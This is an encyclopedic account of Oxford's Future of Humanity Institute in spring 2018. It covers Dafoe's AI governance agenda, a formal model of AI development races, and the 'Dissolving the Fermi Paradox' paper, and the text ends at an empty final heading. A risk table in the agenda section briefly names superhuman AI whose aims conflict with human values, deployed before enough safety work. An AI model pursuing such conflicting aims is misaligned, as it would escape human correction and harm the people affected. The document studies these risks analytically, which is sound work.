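# The Future of Humanity Institute, April to June 2018

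## What the institute was and what it was working on in spring 2018

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term future, especially the dangers that could cut it short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, though its staff also included computer scientists and mathematicians. Between April and June 2018, FHI worked on a research agenda on the governance of artificial intelligence, released a paper on why people see no sign of alien civilisations, and began hiring on a larger scale than before.

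### Origins and research areas

According to the *FHI Final Report*, FHI was initially set up for only three years. The founding money came from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist whose gift to Oxford also created what is now the Oxford Martin School. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, an independent chronology, gives June 2005 as the founding date, although FHI's first achievements report counts from November of that year. Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, such as the use of drugs to improve memory or attention. The emphasis then moved towards catastrophic risks and advanced AI, the subject of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). By the end of 2016, a year in which FHI reported growing by one third, its research had settled into four areas: macrostrategy, technical AI safety, AI strategy and biological risk.

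Macrostrategy was FHI's name for the study of how present actions affect the very long-term future. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) describes its task as working out which "crucial considerations" determine what is at stake. Bostrom uses that term for a fact or argument that would overturn a plan rather than just adjust it. The central concept is existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. FHI treated such risks as a separate category from other disasters because no later generation would exist, or have the opportunity, to make up for the loss.

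Some of this work was very abstract. In 2017 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposed that advanced civilisations might be lying dormant until the universe cools. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings, so a fixed store of energy allows more computation when *T* is lower. The three estimated that waiting could multiply the amount of computation by up to 10³⁰. If they were right, advanced civilisations could exist even though we see no sign of them. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that a civilisation can already transfer the entropy from its computers to the many physical systems that are not yet at maximum entropy, and so gains nothing by waiting.

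Technical AI safety was closer to ordinary computer science. Owain Evans and three co-authors studied how a program could learn by trial and error from rewards, known as reinforcement learning, without making disastrous errors. In their scheme, a person watches the program and blocks any catastrophic action. A second program learns to imitate the person's interventions and then takes over the watching. On Atari games, this prevented every catastrophe when the catastrophes were simple to recognise. It reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them, which is a serious limit for a method meant for cases where even one failure is unacceptable.

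FHI first used the term "AI strategy" for the study of how geopolitics, institutions and long-run trends would affect the development of advanced AI. By 2018 the usual term was "AI governance", which meant both the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, and the study of them. The best-known product was a survey of several hundred machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace, Evans, Allan Dafoe and others, first posted in May 2017. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was instead about automating every human occupation, the corresponding figure was about 120 years. The two milestones are close in meaning, so the gap is a reason not to rely on either number. FHI cautioned in its update that surveys of this kind "are not necessarily accurate forecasts".

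The fourth area was biological risk from especially dangerous pathogens, whether natural or engineered. In mid-2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie were writing a paper on whether spending to prevent the worst biological disasters is cost-effective. The published version, in the journal *Health Security*, roughly estimates the chance that biotechnology leads to extinction and compares the cost of reducing that chance with the cost of conventional biosecurity. Preventing extinction came out as more cost-effective even on low estimates of that chance, because the calculation counts the lives of all future generations. Giving those lives little weight would change the result. Millett also did more practical work, including training for people who oversee samples of the Ebola virus.

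Some researchers worked in more than one area. Sandberg wrote on both great-power war and alien civilisations, and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, worked on AI safety while co-writing the paper on the lack of evidence for alien civilisations. FHI also had research associates with jobs elsewhere, such as Jan Leike at the AI company DeepMind. Its spending was still modest, expected to be about £1.3 million for 2017.

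### The quarterly updates as evidence

FHI described its work in a post on its website every three months. The series goes back at least to Future of Humanity Institute (2016), an account of that year's workshops, and was still running in 2020. The updates usually opened with a few highlights, followed by new papers, talks, staff changes and vacancies. Some updates had a paragraph for each researcher. The seasonal titles can mislead readers about dates. "Winter 2017" covers October to December 2017, but "Winter 2020" covers January to March 2020, as the Future of Humanity Institute explained in that update's opening line.

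There are no public readership figures for FHI's updates, but their contents make the intended audience fairly clear. The mid-2017 update included the state of FHI's finances, a contact for prospective donors, and an invitation to people with a machine-learning background to apply for internships. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, reposted the whole text as *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017). The *EA Newsletter*, which had around 50,000 subscribers in spring 2018, carried a shorter digest of FHI's news. It was a monthly bulletin for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good.

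FHI's updates to its supporters are good evidence for who worked there, what they were working on and when a paper came out, but poor evidence for whether the work mattered, since an institute has every reason to emphasise its successes to supporters. They also mix finished work with plans. According to the mid-2017 update, Drexler was making progress towards a publication on AI safety and AI services, but the report that fits this description, *Reframing Superintelligence*, appeared only in 2019. GovAI (2018), the governance group inside FHI, claimed more than ten research outputs for 2018, including the survey of AI researchers, which had been public and widely reported in the press since 2017. It is legitimate to count a paper when its journal version comes out, but a reader who adds up FHI's reports will count some work twice.

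### FHI at the start of April 2018

The most important recent change was the creation of the Governance of AI Program, which the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced in its update for the last quarter of 2017. Its co-directors were Bostrom and Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. The programme would follow current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but its main subject would be future, more advanced systems. Individual researchers had already been doing such work under the heading of AI strategy, and it now had a named programme. According to the same update, four FHI researchers went to Geneva in December for the annual meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, where they ran a side event on global catastrophic biological risks.

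On 20 February 2018, FHI researchers and colleagues at OpenAI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and several other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report forecasts how criminals, states and others might misuse AI in the near term and proposes ways to prevent it. On 1 March FHI published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, which, according to the institute's summary, places China's AI strategy in the context of its earlier plans for science and technology.

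FHI therefore entered the quarter with a new programme, two widely relevant reports completed, and more posts to fill. A job notice in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI March 2018 Newsletter* (2018) invited applications for a senior administrator by 20 April.

### The quarter's work, item by item

No copy of FHI's own update for April to June 2018 has been found. The best substitutes are FHI's publications list and the 2018 issues of the EA Newsletter from April onwards. They give a fair idea of what FHI did, though not of what it chose to tell its supporters. Both are incomplete. The publications list has about a dozen titles for 2018, mostly without a month, and only two have preprint numbers from the quarter. The newsletter had an FHI entry in April and another in June, but none in the issues of 10 May or 11 July. The *June Update* of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit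 that promotes new technologies, adds one meeting to the record.

| Item | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Online judgment games with the research group Ought | Under way by 13 April | EA Newsletter |
| Deadline for the senior administrator post | 20 April | Future of Life Institute |
| "Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress" | June | Preprint number in the Future of Humanity Institute list |
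| "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" | June | Preprint number in the same list |
| Stuart Armstrong at a meeting on AI coordination | Around 8–10 June | Foresight Institute |
| Podcast interviews with Dafoe and Sandberg | By 16 June | EA Newsletter, June issue |
| Applications for the Research Scholars Programme | Open by 16 June | EA Newsletter, June issue |

The project with Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, asked members of the public to play one of two games and gave them feedback on their progress. They either judged political claims or practised Fermi estimation, which means reaching a rough figure for an unfamiliar quantity by breaking it into parts that are easier to guess. The purpose was to collect data for AI safety. Considered human judgments are slow and expensive to obtain, so the researchers wanted to know whether a machine could predict them from a large number of quick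 ones. If it could, developers might train AI systems on what people would conclude after reflection and not just on their first reactions. Evans and six co-authors described the work in "Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning". FHI lists the paper under 2018 without a month, so only the data collection can be dated to the quarter with confidence.

"Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress" was a joint paper on measurement, with Dafoe and Miles Brundage among its authors. Researchers usually report progress in AI as a better score on some test. The paper proposed also counting the data, computing power, expert knowledge, human supervision and development time that a system requires. A new system then counts as an advance if no earlier system could match its combination of performance and resources, for example if it gets the same score with far less data.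 This is a sensible correction to rankings based on scores alone, and it matters for governance because the resources a capability requires help determine who can have it. The EA Newsletter of 16 June 2018 listed the paper under the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, not FHI.

During the quarter, Dafoe discussed the politics of AI on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Sandberg appeared on the same podcast to explain new answers to the Fermi paradox, and another interview with him, on nuclear war and solar flares, had been released by the time of the July newsletter. Armstrong's meeting was a one-day event that the Foresight Institute held around an effective altruism conference in June. Organisations concerned with the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual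 work, discussed how they might coordinate.

Several items from that summer fall near the edge of the quarter, and secondary sources do not always date them reliably. Timelines Wiki lists a "final" version of the survey of AI researchers on 1 June and the Fermi paper on 30 June, but the Fermi preprint's number is from early June. Dates on the first or last day of a month look like placeholders. The survey's journal version came out in July. Bostrom also spoke at an event in Parliament on making AI safe for humans, which CSER, the Cambridge centre, included in its own report of activities. The event did not appear in the newsletter until August and probably also took place in July.

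Drexler's "Molecular Imprinting: The missing piece in the puzzle of abiogenesis?" also appears to have come out just after this period. The preprint seems to date from July, and the first notice of it is in the EA Newsletter of 7 August 2018. Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter. In molecular imprinting, a material sets around a molecule and keeps a cavity of its shape, which can then bind molecules of the same kind. Drexler asked whether something similar helped chemistry on the early Earth move towards copying itself. The subject is connected to FHI's other work because the chance of life arising is one of the most uncertain quantities in the Fermi paper that Drexler had just co-written. Dafoe's research agenda, which the governance team was working on during the spring, came out at the end of August.

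## Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) sets out the questions that Dafoe thought researchers should answer to help humanity manage the transition to advanced AI. The title page dates the first draft to July 2017 and version 1.0 to 27 August 2018, so the spring quarter fell in the last months of drafting. Dafoe was still adding material during the quarter or soon after it, since he cites at least seven works from May or June 2018. One is an OpenAI analysis of 16 May, which found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every three and a half months. The finished document has 53 pages and 118 footnotes. Dafoe wrote most of it and thanked about forty people for their help.

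### How the scheme took shape

In a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, Dafoe still called the subject AI strategy. He began with war, where a few very large conflicts account for most deaths in battle. Extrapolating from the record, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more, although none has ever happened. Dafoe reasoned similarly that a small chance of an extreme outcome from AI can matter more than a common but limited harm. Such extrapolation is fragile because it goes far beyond the data. Dafoe said that a related figure, 10,000 trillion possible future lives, was an aid to thinking that nobody should take too seriously.

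The talk also shows why races between developers became so important to the agenda. Dafoe found it plausible, as a conjecture, that developers can make a finished AI system safe if they have time to test it, but almost certainly cannot otherwise. If that is right, safety depends heavily on whether competition leaves them that time.

In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* by Wiblin and Harris (2018), an 80,000 Hours interview released on 18 May 2018, Dafoe described an agenda "in the works" with three parts: the technical landscape, AI politics and AI governance. In the published agenda, the third part is "AI ideal governance", and "AI governance" is the name of the whole field. Dafoe said in the interview that he had just spoken at a conference in London, and he referred to current systems as "2017 AI". The recording is therefore probably from 2017, and he had probably settled on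 the three parts before the quarter began. He also said the group had published so little because building a community and speaking at events left too little time for research.

### The three parts of the agenda

Dafoe compares the field to planning a new city. Someone has to know the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape), and someone has to understand the different things that developers, residents and businesses want (politics). Ideal governance is the master plan that all these groups might accept.

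Research on the technical landscape would establish what AI systems will be able to do, when, and in what order. Dafoe starts with whether many abilities could arrive at almost the same time. This might happen if progress depends on several inputs and the scarcest one sets the limit. In his example, progress equals min(*X*, *Y*, *Z*), so if *Y* and *Z* are at 1 and *X* is at 0, raising *X* to 1 takes progress from 0 to 1. In the same way, one good idea could have very large effects in a world with plenty of computing power and data but poor algorithms. Dafoe cites authors on both sides, and notes that technological progress has usually been gradual and uneven. The answer matters for the rest of the agenda because there is little point in planning for a sequence of new abilities if they all arrive together.

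Dafoe also asked how much safety costs. On the optimistic view, preventing catastrophes adds 1–10% to the cost of a system. On a middle view it adds 10–100%, and on the pessimistic view more than 100%, perhaps far more. He included "We don't know" among the possible positions. Ordinary incentives may be enough if safety is cheap and a small lead brings little reward, but governments may need extreme measures if safety is expensive and a small lead brings a large reward.

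The part on AI politics covers how governments, companies, researchers and the public will compete and cooperate over AI. Dafoe asks whether autonomous weapons would let a dictator suppress protests without the consent of soldiers, whose refusal has sometimes brought down governments. He also asks whether countries will subsidise national AI companies and shut out foreign ones, and in what circumstances a state would take control of AI research or make it secret. Public opinion could also change policy suddenly. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration already knew about Soviet progress and tried to play down the launch, but public alarm led the United States to reorganise its technology policy within months. Dafoe considers such questions pivotal because politics will help decide whether profit, national security or a wider human interest guides the development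 of AI. Political failures could also cause a catastrophe well before AI reaches human level.

Ideal governance concerns what people should build if they could cooperate. Researchers would look for values that different groups share, and for institutions that could stop a dangerous AI project without becoming tyrannical. Dafoe sees a tension between autonomy and security, which may require surveillance or central control. In his 2017 talk he had suggested that any organisation developing very powerful AI should at least have a written constitution, enough openness for outsiders to check that it follows the constitution, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders.

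He gave two reasons for doing this work early. Rivals may cooperate more readily if they can see a long-term plan that respects their interests. People may also find it easier to agree on sharing future wealth while nobody knows who will have it. Dafoe called this part the least developed, and it fills only four pages. He advised the field to recruit political scientists and constitutional scholars and to learn from what they already know.

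### The extreme risks

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophe.

| Risk | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Lie detection, manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere move power from the public to leaders |
| War between great powers, possibly nuclear | A large advantage from striking first, or a shift in power, tempts a state to attack; or a crisis escalates faster than people can manage |
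| Superhuman AI whose aims conflict with human values | Developers deploy a system before they have done enough safety work, which is more likely in a race |
| Gradual loss of values | Competitors repeatedly give up things they care about in order to keep their wealth and power |

The last risk could come from a long series of choices that each make sense for the person or group making them, without any accident or war. Dafoe described all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He thought good institutions could greatly reduce the risks and "plausibly" eliminate them. That claim seems too strong for the third risk. If the pessimistic view of safety in his agenda is right, institutions could give researchers more time, but the technical problem might remain unsolved.

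### A race in which safety costs speed

Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition with large gains from being ahead of others. Such a race gives competitors reason to sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. For a formal model, he cites *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 FHI technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

In the model, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. A higher *µ* therefore makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

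A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose every team chooses the same *s*, and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. There is also a cost. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, so it expects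 to lose *ε*/*n*. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). When *e* and *µ* are both 1, this is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

The result changes if every team knows every team's capability. Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can keep its lead with a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*. This means the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is narrower.

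The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to small cases with *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Fewer teams and less hostility make these races safer, but more knowledge, surprisingly, makes them more dangerous. This complicates governance, because rivals need information about one another to check whether others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also prevent teams from building trust. In the agenda, Dafoe raises a possible way around the problem when he asks whether inspectors could examine a system's objectives without learning much about its capabilities.

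The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity towards each other, that each makes one choice, and that everyone knows exactly how safe a given level of precaution is. Armstrong and colleagues mention several such simplifications. The model also omits government, and in a LessWrong forum discussion, *AI arms race*, one reader suggested adding a regulator. Another suggestion was that developers would need some safety to make their systems work. Either change could lower the risk, though the second would help only with faults that developers notice before it is too late. Dafoe also doubted that close races are always the most dangerous, and cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. The percentages therefore help show how the incentives work, but they are not forecasts.

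Dafoe next considers how states could avoid a race or end one. He describes four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest. The first would set safety standards, which he thinks is feasible and almost certainly worth doing. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

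AI is harder to control than nuclear technology in at least one respect. As Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris, some steps in producing nuclear material make sense mainly for a country that wants a bomb, so inspectors can look for those steps. A powerful AI system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one too. In the agenda, he added that states may struggle to agree on what compliance means, to verify it, and to protect themselves if another state cheats. But he thought states might come to see racing as a threat to everyone's survival, which would favour cooperation.

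### Objections and replies

Some critics of work on future AI say that it neglects people harmed by existing systems. Dafoe answers in his preface that he does not claim extreme dangers are likely, or even that they are the most important. He chose them because they often need earlier preparation, because markets are less likely to deal with them, and because he was writing for readers who already gave them priority. In the interview he also listed dangers that could arise from the AI of 2017 with more data, sensors and computing power: mass unemployment, global monopolies, automated repression, and the detection of the submarines that countries rely on to deter a nuclear attack.

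This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agenda depends on superintelligence, but a weaker one to concerns about present harms, because these examples are also large in scale and mostly still to come. Racial bias, for instance, comes up mainly when Dafoe describes how Google removed the label "gorilla" from its photo service after the software had applied it to Black people. He uses the case to show that quick fixes do not generalise.

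A second objection concerns the forecasts. Dafoe opens the agenda with figures from the survey of AI researchers, who gave roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI within a decade and 25% within two. In a footnote, he shares FHI's caution about the survey because the respondents were not experts at forecasting and nobody had tested how accurate their probabilities were. His argument does not need exact numbers, because even a modest chance of such a large change would justify some research. That is convincing, but in the abstract he writes with more confidence than in the footnote that experts expect superhuman abilities in strategic areas "in the coming decades".

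Extrapolating from past performance also has problems. Dafoe gave Wiblin and Harris the example of the Atari game Frostbite, which AI systems played very badly until the middle of 2015. The trend then suggested that they would reach human level between 2050 and 2100, but they passed it within about a year.

Dafoe largely agreed with the objection that talking about a "race" can help to start one, and cited a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the harm that such language can do. His own example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin seems to have made it off the cuff, while talking to students about their science projects. He also said that Russia would share its AI with other countries, but most reports left that out. Dafoe urged people to choose their words carefully, because a government may take more risks if it thinks a rival believes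 there is a race.

The agenda itself is less cautious. Dafoe asks how states could escape a race, but also how a leading team could keep its lead, perhaps by making its research secret. Good answers to the second question would help a government that had already decided to compete.

### After publication

The evidence for the agenda's influence comes mostly from people close to it. GovAI listed it first among its 2018 reports, and the Future of Life Institute interviewed Dafoe about it on a podcast. In January 2019 GovAI, by then called the Center for the Governance of AI, published a report on American public opinion about AI, a subject on which Dafoe had called for surveys. The Center defined "transformative AI" more narrowly than Dafoe had, reserving the term for systems whose effects may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. His definition covered AI that could radically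 change welfare, wealth or power, and he had kept it broad so that researchers would not overlook changes that seem small at first.

By 2026 the trade-off between safety and speed was a practical problem for companies. At the end of November Dario Amodei, whom Dafoe had thanked in 2018 and who headed the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

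In the 2013 model, a lead this narrow gives a company a strong reason to cut back on safety. Anthropic did the opposite, at least for six weeks. Perhaps AI companies are less hostile to each other than in the worst cases, or perhaps customers, employees and governments reward caution in ways that the model doesn't include. Six weeks may also be a smaller sacrifice than it appears. One decision isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and much depends on whether rivals use the time to get ahead.

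A joint slowdown would avoid that problem, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended agreements of this kind, but American competition law may prevent them. In an earlier essay, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that gives customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down alone. Dafoe's agenda covers many obstacles to cooperation between states but does not discuss this legal obstacle to cooperation between companies.

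Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei's November essay contains five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz goes through in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. These proposals are much more specific than anything in the 2018 agenda. The evaluators, for example, are a possible answer to Dafoe's question of whether outsiders can tell that a system is safe. The speed limit deals with self-improvement,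 which he had listed as one of several ways progress could suddenly accelerate.

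## The paper "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox"

While Dafoe was finishing the agenda, his colleagues Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord released *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), a paper on the much older question of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. The paper argues that this absence should not surprise anyone who takes proper account of how little people know about the origins of life and intelligence. It does not propose a new theory of where the aliens are.

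### The paradox and the Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and even slow ships could cross it in roughly 100 million years (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*). A species that could travel between stars has therefore had plenty of time to reach Earth. Fermi only asked the question, and according to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), David Viewing was probably the first to set out the paradox explicitly, in 1975.

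Estimates of how many civilisations there should be usually start from the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake introduced in 1961:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

*N* is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The last column of the table gives the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used in their own calculation.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
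| *R*\* | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| *f*p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| *n*e | Earth-like planets in each system that has planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| *f*l | Fraction of those planets on which life starts | Almost 0 to 1, from a separate model |
| *f*i | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| *f*c | Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
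| *L* | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Astronomers know the first two factors fairly well, but they have only one example of the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence. People who use the equation generally admit this, but still choose a plausible value for each factor and get a single number for *N*. In the interview *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described a joke among researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) that they belong to two schools. One expects thousands or millions of civilisations in the galaxy, and the other expects about one, which is us.

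### Why best guesses mislead

A point estimate is a single best guess used in place of a range of possible values. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" shows what can go wrong with point estimates through an invented example, in which the chance that a civilisation arises around any one star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely.

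The obvious best guess for each of the nine factors is 0.1. The chance of a civilisation per star is then 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be a real paradox for anyone who reasoned this way.

The result is very different if the factors can vary. If all nine are 0.2, the galaxy should have about 51,000 civilisations. If six are 0.1 and three are 0.01, it should have 0.1, so it is probably empty. The average over all possible combinations is still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for most of it, and in half of all cases the expected number is below nine. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" draws the nine factors at random many times and finds that the galaxy is empty in 21.45% of cases. Multiplying the best guesses gives the right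 average here, but it is a mistake to assume that one should expect to see that average.

Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that the same mistake can affect estimates of risk. The chance that a laboratory accident starts a pandemic, for example, is also a product of several uncertain numbers, such as the chances that someone drops a test tube and that an infected person leaves the building.

### The calculation

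The authors first applied this idea to published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation. They picked one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated the process many times. This gave about a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. For the observable universe, the paper gives 10%, while Sandberg put the figure at about 8% in the interview. The authors thought these figures were probably too low, because people who doubt that aliens exist seldom publish estimates.

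They then made their own estimate of what science can rule out. For most factors they used a log-uniform distribution, which gives each tenfold range the same probability. A civilisation is then as likely to last between 100 and 1,000 years as between one billion and 10 billion.

They treated the origin of life, or abiogenesis, differently. Suppose life starts at an average rate *λ* per unit of volume and time, in a suitable volume *V* over a time *t*. The expected number of starts on a planet is *λVt*, and the chance of at least one is

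*f*l = 1 − *e*^(−*λVt*).

Life starts on more than 99% of suitable planets if *λVt* is 5, but on only about one in 10²⁰ if *λVt* is 10⁻²⁰. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives *λVt* a log-normal distribution, a bell curve over orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. In about half of the draws from this distribution, life starts on nearly every suitable planet. In much of the other half, life is so rare that a second example is unlikely anywhere in the observable universe.

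The combined result was a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was still about 27 million, although the median was less than one.

These are prior probabilities, which don't take into account the Fermi observation that we see no sign of other civilisations. Including it raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%. The ranges are wide because the strength of this evidence depends on what aliens would do and what astronomers would have noticed. Sandberg went through the cases for the galaxy in an online Q&A, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. If the observation means only that people have checked about 1,000 stars, the probability rises from 52% to 53%. If it means that there is no civilisation within about 60 light years,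 the probability rises to 57%.

Astronomers have also looked for galaxies in which a civilisation is using a large share of the starlight, and found none. If half of all civilisations would want to do this and 1% of those would succeed, the figure becomes 66%. It reaches 99.6% only if civilisations tend to settle the whole galaxy and people would have noticed. The highest figures therefore depend more on assumptions about how aliens behave than on astronomical observations.

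### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation visible across the galaxy must be extremely unlikely, and he called this the Great Filter. According to Mills and colleagues, he listed nine steps, eight of which are in Earth's past. If the filter is one of those eight, humanity has been lucky and may have a long future. If it is the last step, civilisations like ours nearly always fail before they spread, which would be a serious warning about existential risk. Bostrom therefore hoped that people would not find life elsewhere, because a second origin of life nearby would suggest that the early steps are easy and make a later filter more likely.

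Sandberg, Drexler and Ord concluded that the empty sky is mostly evidence for an early filter. Learning that *N* is small lowers the estimate of every factor, especially the most uncertain ones. Sandberg compared the factors to a row of springs: compressing the row moves the loose springs a long way and the stiff ones hardly at all. If the uncertainties are independent bell curves over orders of magnitude, each factor's share of the change is proportional to the square of its standard deviation. With standard deviations of 50 for the origin of life and 2 for a civilisation's lifetime, the origin of life accounts for more than 99% of their combined change. The empty sky should therefore add only slightly to people's existing worries about humanity's survival.

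This does not mean that humanity is safe. As Sandberg said, a filter in the past is compatible with any level of danger from nuclear war or engineered diseases. He added that the argument would fail if scientists could narrow the uncertainty in the early factors to less than the uncertainty in the lifetime of a civilisation, which is about seven orders of magnitude. The empty sky would then be worse news about the future.

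### From slides to headlines

The paper took a long time to come out. In its update for the first quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that Ord and his two co-authors had finished it. Sandberg's slides for a talk to British SETI researchers that year already had the same title. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, released on 8 May 2018, Wiblin spoke of the paper as already published, but the authors did not post it to the preprint site arXiv until 6 June. They had submitted it to a Royal Society journal, but the 2020 entry for *Dissolving the Fermi paradox* (2018) in Oxford's research archive is labelled "Not published" and "Not peer reviewed". Oxford nevertheless entered it in the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, as a working paper in philosophy.

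Reporters covered the paper in late June. In the Fortune article *We May Be All Alone in the Known Universe*, Kelleher (2018) wrote that the researchers had found it "quite likely that humans are alone in the observable universe". The prior probability of this was 38%, and it rises well above one half only on strong assumptions about alien behaviour. Kelleher also quoted the researchers' warning that their conclusion "does not mean that we are alone" and that they were describing a state of knowledge, not a new measurement. Elon Musk replied "So strange" to another article about the paper, then wrote that any chance of being alone was a further reason to extend life beyond Earth.

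The authors share some of the blame, since Kelleher also quotes Sandberg as seeing a "fairly high likelihood" that humans are alone. Sandberg was more careful in his list of questions and answers, where he answered "No" when asked whether the authors claim that we are alone in the universe. By 3 July the popular blog Slate Star Codex had also covered the paper, introducing it in *SSC Journal Club* (2018) as "important enough to be worth sharing" even late.

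### How uncertain is the origin of life?

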